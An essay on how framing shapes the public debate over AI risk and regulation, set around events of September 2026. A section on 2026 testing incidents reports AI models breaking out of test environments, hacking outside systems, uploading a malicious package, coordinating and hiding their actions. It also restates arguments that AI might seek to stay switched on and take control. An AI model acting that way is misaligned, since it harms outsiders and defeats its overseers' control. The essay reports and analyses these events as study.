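# Framing effects in public debate about AI risk and regulation

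## What a frame is, and how AI risk is being argued over

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A framing effect is the change in people's judgement that a frame causes. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied framing since the 1970s, on subjects including epidemics and rallies by hate groups.

AI regulation is an awkward subject for the study of framing, because the people who argue about it also argue about how to describe the argument. Some hold that the main issue is existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others point to present harms, which AI already causes or soon will, such as biased decisions, job loss, deepfakes and the burdens of data centres. Still others think the real issue is the people raising the alarm and what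 they want. In September 2026, people applied all of these competing descriptions to the same handful of events within about two weeks.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

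The next day Coxon gave an interview, published in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what racing would do to the company later.

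By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune. Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

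On Saturday 12 September the chief executive of Anthropic, the company Coxon had just left, joined in by calling for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same disposition and more ability could take over the entire internet.

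He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

Pacing, he added, did not mean halting.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman both said the same day that they shared Amodei's concerns. But President Trump, speaking in Ireland on Sunday 13 September, called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising them (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He described AI as a race in which the United States leads China, and said "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same frame when he warned that an emergency session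 of Congress to regulate AI would lose the race. On Monday Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

Two earlier documents are background to this debate. One is a single-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Morris (2026), in *VET*, lists Amodei, Altman, Bill Gates, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

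Amodei's essay took its vocabulary from the second document, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case slowing ever became necessary. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for the opposite emphasis, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against a future in which a few companies and governments hold control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

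### Four descriptions of the same two weeks

For Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, September was an alarm: people close to the technology had seen something dangerous and were telling everyone else.

Others saw the alarm about AI as a panic. Sociologists define a moral panic as public alarm that is out of proportion to the threat and directed at a simplified culprit. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued on 24 September that existing laws, with some modification, could deal with any threat from AI, and that rushed regulation would be bad. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, took a milder view, calling anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of conversation absurd and irresponsible.

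David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, saw a bid for control. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is a worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

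Some saw the talk of extinction as a distraction. On 10 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that talk of doom had made those companies richer while AI was already doing harm. The next day Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe extinction claims miss real risks such as economic and social upheaval. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and said the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story.

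These labels oversimplify the writers' views and hide much of what they disagree about. Marcus defended Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's career and politics, and also accepted that many staff at the two companies believe what they say. Sacks told the companies that slowing down would be responsible if their unreleased models scared them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but found that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

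### Same facts, different words

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things, and the best-known framing experiment tested the kind that matters less in the AI debate.

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different but logically equal words. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease, which would otherwise kill 600. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

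- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Of this group, 72% chose A. Another group, of 155, read the same story with different descriptions of the programmes:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 will.

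With this wording, 78% chose D. But C is the same as A, since if 200 of the 600 people live then 400 die, and D is the same as B. On average, 200 people survive under each option. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives should pick A and C, and someone who likes the gamble should pick B and D. Instead, support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost.

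Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. The wording changes the starting point, so readers tend to count up from 600 dead when they see "saved" and down from 600 alive when they see "die".

A toy calculation shows why this reverses the choice. Suppose the felt weight of a number of lives, saved or lost, is its square root. Saving 200 for certain then weighs about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 weighs a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the certain option is more attractive. Losing 400 for certain weighs 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 weighs two-thirds of 24.5, or about 16.3, so the gamble is less painful.

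*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment across 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) raised a more serious problem by finding that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared. On that reading, many of the original respondents understood A and C as different programmes, so they were not contradicting themselves.

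Pure equivalence framing appears in talk about AI. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that everyone dies, which could be restated as a less than 90% chance that humanity is still here in ten years. The restatement gives the same odds but would make a very different headline.

### Same issue, different emphasis

Most of what happened in September was emphasis framing, which stresses different considerations about the same issue, such as safety or innovation. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) reported a well-known experiment on this in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. They showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose report presented the rally as a matter of free speech were more willing to tolerate it than students whose report presented it as a threat to public order.

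Here the two versions are not logically equivalent. Free speech and public order are different, real considerations, and a person who changes their mind when reminded of one has made no mistake. The charge of irrationality raised by the disease problem therefore does not apply. If someone supports an AI rule after hearing about runaway agents, then supports it less after hearing about China, the change alone does not show whether they are easily swayed or are weighing two things that both matter.

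A September post by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, shows how the same document can be framed in different ways. Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Lind paired the post with a statement by Trump and read both as support for relying mainly on existing law. Karpf cited it to argue that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable. Khan had also written that new efforts can and must go ahead alongside enforcement, which does not fit well with Lind's use of the post. Lind quoted that sentence but emphasized other points.

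A single word or phrase in a headline can also frame a story, by giving readers a judgement before they have any facts. Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, a word for someone who exposes wrongdoing, although the article reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Fortune's headline called the same episode an "AI doomer moment".

### What a frame contains

The communication scholar Robert Entman offered the most widely used checklist for frames in *Framing* (1993). He describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. The table applies his list to Amodei's essay and Lind's article.

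| Function | Alarm: Amodei | Panic: Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI's abilities may outrun people's capacity to understand and control them | Alarm about extinction invites rushed, sweeping regulation |
| Cause | AI now helps to build better AI, and commercial competition rewards speed | People treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce, medicine and so on |
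| Moral judgement | Building too fast is reckless, though refusing to build deprives people of benefits | Relying on existing law is the rational position, and haste makes bad rules |
| Remedy | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide | Existing law, with modifications as needed |

Amodei and Lind hardly contradict each other in individual rows of the table. Lind could accept that AI now speeds up AI research, and Amodei could accept that hospitals and armies need different rules. They disagree about which problem is the central one. A reader who accepts either answer in the top row will easily accept the rest of that column, which makes frames both powerful and hard to argue with directly.

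Entman did not require a frame to include every element. Coxon's warning included a problem, a cause (the race between companies) and a fierce moral judgement. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone is supposed to do about it. Amodei's plan answered that question four days later, on terms he chose.

### How frames work, and when they fail

*Framing Theory* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, gives the usual account of how framing works. It starts from a simple model of an attitude. A person holds several considerations about a proposal, each with a value (how good or bad the proposal looks in that respect) and a weight (how much that consideration matters to the person). The attitude is the sum of each value times its weight, with the weights adding up to one.

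Suppose someone rates an AI safety rule at +2 for safety and −1 for innovation. With equal weights, their attitude is 0.5, or mild support. If a speaker leads them to give safety 80% of the weight, it rises to 1.4. If a speaker leads them to give innovation 80% instead, it falls to −0.4, or mild opposition. In both cases, their view of how the rule would affect safety and innovation has not changed. On this model, ordinary persuasion changes the values, and emphasis framing changes the weights. Most speeches do both, which makes the two hard to separate in an experiment.

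Chong and Druckman describe three steps by which a speaker changes the weights. First, the consideration must already be in the person's memory, so a frame built on something the listener has never heard of won't work. Second, it must come to mind at the moment of judgement. Recent or repeated mention helps with this, often without the person noticing. Finally, people who are motivated to think about the matter judge whether the consideration is relevant and strong, so a frame that comes to mind easily can still fail.

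Lichtenberg's comparison of Coxon with earlier defectors is relevant to the role of memory in framing. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly a million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the different response to Coxon to a change in the audience. Opposition to data centres became a majority view around February and March 2026, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates. People who already had a grievance against AI could connect Coxon's warning to it.

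That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish it. Leike wrote about a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote about everyone dying and gave a date, so Lichtenberg is wrong to call their posts nearly identical. Because both the wording and the audience differed, we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

Luck is another possible explanation. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 150 million views are no reason to believe or disbelieve him.

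Chong and Druckman also include prior beliefs among the limits on a frame's effect, because people with firm opinions tend to keep them. Karpf said much the same about Amodei's essay, arguing that readers who think Amodei is the good man of AI will find responsible leadership in it, while those who think he is a huckster will find more hucksterism.

The credibility of the source also matters, which explains why so much of the September quarrel was about Coxon personally. His unvested shares were a reason to trust him. Detractors called him an entry-level employee, a description Marcus dismissed as absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

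Competition between frames is the limit on framing effects that matters most for a public debate. Early experiments typically showed each person one frame and measured how their opinion changed. Outside the laboratory, people encounter competing frames, meaning opposed frames on the same issue that reach the same audience. Chong and Druckman tested the effects of competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using a proposal to limit urban growth and a rally by a hate group. Opposed frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. A frame that people found convincing had more influence than a weak one, and repeating the weak one did little to increase its influence.

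Anyone who followed the news between 8 and 24 September could have come across all four descriptions. An experiment in which people read only the alarm description, or only the panic one, would probably overstate its effect on that audience. The results may apply better to people who get their news from a single feed.

### Frames, lies and arguments

A speaker can frame an issue using only true statements, by choosing which ones to make, in what order, and how often. Calling something a frame therefore doesn't imply that it is false. Lying, by contrast, requires stating something the speaker believes is untrue and wants others to accept. Every speaker has to frame an issue somehow. Even giving every consideration equal length presents the issue as one in which all considerations matter equally.

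Unlike a frame, an argument has premises and a conclusion, and a critic can deny a premise or show that the conclusion does not follow. In his passage about the swarm, Amodei argues that agents have already behaved this badly and are quickly becoming more capable, so the same behaviour could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. A critic can dispute that forecast. Amodei also opens the essay with the diseases AI might cure and his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. This opening is framing. It presents him as someone who badly wants what AI could bring, even though he wants to slow it down. All of that may be true, but it doesn't support any step of the argument about the swarm.

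Frames often contain claims that go unexamined. Anyone who calls September a panic is claiming that the alarm exceeded the threat, and so needs an estimate of the threat. Coxon's "gambling with our lives" assumes that lives are at stake. "Cartel" relies on motive attribution, which means explaining what people say by what they stand to gain from it. "Distraction" implies that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, a causal effect that researchers can measure. In each case the fair response is to identify the claim and ask for the evidence, even when one likes the frame.

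### The frames that researchers have found

The most thorough recent attempt to map how people talk about AI is *Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026). They ran topic models, programs that group texts by subject, on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. Older topic models count words and ignore their order, but theirs used numerical representations of meaning, which keep more of the context. They read the texts most typical of each topic, then discussed the topics with people who work in AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT.

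Anthis and colleagues sorted the frames they found into three debates. The debate about method is over whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as companies add computing power. The debate about mind ranges from seeing AI as a passive tool to seeing it as a humanlike "digital mind". The debate about morality is mainly over whether to speed AI up or slow it down. They conclude that people use frames to help with four difficulties: keeping up with the news, talking to people outside their own group, deciding who is responsible for the consequences, and trading one goal against another.

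The study built its categories from the material and did not test a hypothesis, so it can show that a frame exists and how people use it, but not that the frame changed anyone's mind. All the interviewees were AI professionals, and the data end two years before Coxon's post.

Anthis and colleagues also summarise earlier work. Fast and Horvitz reviewed 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster AI development is better), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks.

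Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, instead derived her categories by reasoning. She scores each narrative on three questions about AI: whether it is good or bad, how capable it is, and how fast it will improve and spread. In the hype narrative, AI is good and capable, and will improve and spread fast. The doom narrative is the same except that AI is bad. In the denial narrative, AI is bad and does not work very well. The normalcy narrative falls nearer the middle on these questions, and is the only one for which it really helps to ask about capability and speed separately.

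Morris does not count how common each narrative is, and her scheme is not neutral. She thinks all four exaggerate, and she faults Doom for leading the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events". Hubinger's figure was above 10%, so one of them is badly wrong about the probability, and we can't tell which by sorting narratives.

Her account of the one-sentence 2023 statement is more useful. She notes that some signatories may have wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Journalists then wrote headlines implying that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

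These lists only partly match the arguments of September 2026. All of them include the alarm in some form, as existential risk, as Doom, or as the wish to slow down. Gilardi's list includes worry about present harms. None of the lists includes panic, the bid for control, or distraction when that means an accusation rather than a topic. The researchers classified what people say about AI, while Lind, Sacks and Marcus were largely describing what scares the other people in the argument, what those people want, and what they keep everyone else from noticing.

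## The case for warning the public about catastrophe

Some of the best-known people who warn of an AI catastrophe don't work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, left Google in 2023 to campaign about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who helped Hinton invent the methods behind today's AI, turned to activism the same year. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) also lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

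### From a harmless goal to a disaster

In Hinton's account, this could happen without malice. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, relays an example in which someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live better, and would rule that method out.

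More intelligence helps in this example, but Hinton worries that it may not help enough, because developers currently build systems to achieve whatever goal they are given, with human well-being secondary at best. Such a system can derive subgoals, which are intermediate aims that serve the original goal. Staying switched on is a useful subgoal for almost any task, and so is taking control from slower humans, "because that's the way to get stuff done". In November Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent this but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

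In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio argued for telling the public, and not just engineers, because "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He said that the race in which the companies describe themselves as trapped results from their own choices, and that they could slow down but nobody should count on them to do so. Hinton gave a more practical reason after a closed briefing for senators that month, saying that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models on the government's behalf, and he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

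### The low-bar argument

All of this could be worth saying even if catastrophe is unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price made the case for that in a short paper prompted by a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the risks of today. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone judging a possible danger can make two mistakes: raising a false alarm or missing a real threat.
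2. Where one mistake costs far more than the other, sensible people put up with many of the cheap kind to avoid the expensive kind. Emergency rooms treat a lot of healthy hearts as possible heart attacks. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent.
3. So the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
4. Extinction would be about as bad as a disaster can get, so the bar for taking it seriously is extremely low.
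5. Many leading AI scientists put the probability well above that bar.

Price compares safety standards in spaceflight and commercial aviation to suggest how much risk from AI is acceptable. Managers at NASA said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. Commercial aviation is much safer, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights by Price's rough count. He suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit for AI risks that threaten the whole species.

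The more people a disaster would kill, the less likely it has to be for a safety rule to be worth its cost. To use invented numbers, suppose a rule costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. If society will spend $10 million to save one life, the rule has to save more than 10,000 lives on average. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the rule saves an average of 100,000 lives times the disaster's probability, so it is worth its cost only if that probability is above 10%. For a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people, it saves an average of 800 million lives times the probability, so it is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 80,000.

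Nobody knows the true probability. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests averaging over a range of values, for example from a poll of experts in several fields. This gives pessimists a lot of influence. If nine experts out of ten say one in a million and the tenth says 10%, the average is just over 1%, far above the threshold in the example. The nine would barely lower the average by cutting their own estimates to zero, so they would have to show that the tenth expert's estimate should be disregarded.

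Price reaches a similar conclusion about the burden of proof, which he thinks falls much more heavily on those who want to set the risk aside. He would be sceptical of dismissive experts too, unless they have honestly estimated the chance that they are wrong. The weak spot is the membership of the panel, since one badly informed pessimist moves the average as much as a well-informed one. (Here the pessimists are hardly a fringe: over half the AI researchers in a survey Alexander cites gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.)

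By the same arithmetic, a precaution that does enough harm is not worth taking. If another rule removed the same tenth of the risk but delayed medical advances that would have saved a million people, it would be worth adopting only if the probability of extinction exceeded 1 in 800. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should support the first rule and oppose the second. The low-bar argument is therefore a good reason to investigate and discuss the risk, but a much weaker reason to back any particular bill.

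### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

If small probabilities of enormous losses count, the argument seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises in return to save a trillion lives by magic. You don't believe it, but however small a probability you assign, the stranger can promise enough lives to outweigh it. Some real cases partly resemble this. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Leben recalls a lawsuit that tried to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, and calls the objection behind it "almost laughable".

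Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but denies that it applies, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason tolerably well about chances of about 1 in 100 and, with practice, 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves around 1 in a billion. Very remote possibilities also tend to come in opposing pairs, as in Pascal's original wager, where one god might reward belief and another might punish it. A one-in-a-billion chance that an AI rule saves humanity is hard to weigh against an equal chance that the same rule dooms it.

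That answers the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not the objection that they are invented. A figure of 10% isn't small, but it may still rest on very little evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues for dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence, because a crowd of experts shares the same biases as everyone else and can't substitute for evidence. Price answers that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people managing risks routinely have to work with rough, disputed estimates. The Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, but they had designed the part that failed, and Price concedes that expertise about AI is less clear-cut. He gives a good reason to use rough numbers when there are no better ones, but improving those numbers requires evidence about how AI systems behave.

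### When fear is reasonable

*Nature*'s editorial called the warnings "fearmongering". One defence is that fear is sometimes the correct response. Someone who smells smoke at night and feels nothing has misjudged the situation, as has someone who panics over burnt toast. If so, critics can't object to a warning merely because it frightens people. They have to show that the fear is out of proportion to the danger. Bengio told the Security Council that people are "rightly worried" and that the task is to channel their concern into productive action. In his open letter to AI researchers (2026), he admits that he once took the danger too lightly himself, playing down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless.

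This defence holds only if the fear stays in proportion to the evidence. Amodei (2026) set out this condition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, months before he called for a slowdown. He objected to "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. He also acknowledged that the risks might never materialise. He wanted limited rules at first, and stronger ones only if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

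An article in Lawfare quotes another of his conditions, that the search for evidence should be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Someone who becomes more afraid after every alarming report but never less afraid after a reassuring one isn't following the evidence.

Actual warnings meet these standards unevenly. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", then immediately described the future as uncertain and debated. Hinton suggests what to do about the dangers he fears, but his talk of "alien beings" is close to the science-fiction language that Amodei blamed for the backlash. Coxon's line that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" includes a date but no probability, so a reader can't tell how afraid to be.

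It also matters whether anyone can act on the warning. If the odds of catastrophe were fixed, warning the public would mostly make people miserable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

### The 2026 testing incidents

This side now relies mainly on evidence from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the purpose. According to OpenAI (2026), the models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, thought the disclosure sounded more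 like science fiction than a technical report. The immediate harm was limited, but later investigation gave a more disturbing picture, of hundreds of agents working together and hiding what they had done.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed, then searched much more widely and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

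In July, Anthropic thought the model had simply believed what its testers told it, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. For a fuller assessment in September, its researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had seen no warning of anything this severe in its checks before release.

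Those who warn of catastrophe see these cases as observed examples of behaviour they could previously only conjecture. Hinton's argument depends on an AI taking harmful steps towards a harmless goal, and in these cases models pursuing a test score attacked a real company. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He also points out that researchers predicted, years or decades ago, most of the harms now appearing, which is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

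Amodei changed his position on slowing AI. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Hugging Face incident was one of two things that convinced him it was time to slow down. He had named his condition in January, before the evidence arrived, which helped keep his position in proportion to the evidence, although he also decided for himself that the condition had been met.

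Others attribute the same events to bad engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that software test environments are "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Bad engineering is a good explanation for how the models got out, but a weaker one for what they did next.

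The cases also differ. Bengio told the Security Council about coordinated attacks and agents that altered their answers to hide cheating. That description fits the OpenAI incident, but Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. Testers at both companies had given the models a hacking exercise with normal safeguards turned off.

How much these incidents should raise someone's estimate of extinction depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A reader who starts at 1% and thinks they are three times as likely should move to about 3%, because the odds go from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99. A reader who would expect capable models in leaky test environments to behave like this in either world should not move at all. The incidents are strong evidence that models can overstep a task and harm outsiders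 in ways their makers did not foresee, but a prediction of extinction also requires a forecast about much more capable systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months there could be a swarm able to cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be terrible but far less severe than extinction.

### Do critics of regulation ignore safety?

People who take the risk this seriously tend to lose patience with those who oppose regulating it. Price called *Nature*'s dismissal "little short of reckless". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on large AI developers, complained that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. Booth explains that the final law requires companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident.

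One version of the charge that critics of regulation ignore safety is fair. Somebody has to manage a serious risk, so anyone who opposes a rule ought to explain either why the risk isn't serious enough to need managing or how else to manage it. Supporters also ought to explain how the rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Amodei grants that regulations commonly backfire and that people who doubt these risks may turn out to be right.

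The unfair version treats opposition to one bill as proof of indifference. Lind, who called the September alarm a panic, still thought existing law, modified where necessary, should manage the risk. Existing law includes liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care in advance, and it can choose its own precautions, so legislators don't have to guess which ones will suit next year's models. Someone who wants safety can prefer liability to licensing because they think it would work better.

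Liability may not work better. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Victims also can't sue an attacker they can't identify. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed its role without any legal duty to do so. Liability therefore probably needs a disclosure rule of the kind Bores wanted.

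In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) rejects the claim that existing laws are enough. But he also told the Security Council that developers should have to carry liability insurance, which would help when companies can't pay damages. His disagreement with Lind over whether liability is sufficient is about how to achieve safety.

Other critics have answers too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely and argues that work on tangible, pressing problems would reduce even that risk. The Lawfare article faults many AI bills for treating AI as a static, uniform technology and using definitions that may not cover future models. This is a safety concern because a law can't protect people from models it doesn't cover.

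The fair version of the argument still works against critics who offer neither a reason to think the risk is small nor another way to manage it. It also applies to answers with too little detail to assess. President Trump, for example, said that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, which leaves open how that president would find out about an incident that the company involved has no duty to report.

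## The case that fear is being used to win control of AI

In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, which Anthropic supported.

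Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Drawing on years of assessing what companies tell reporters, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Sacks could accept that and keep most of his argument, because a rule can protect large companies from competition even if everyone who campaigned for it was honest.

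### How a safety rule can protect the companies it restrains

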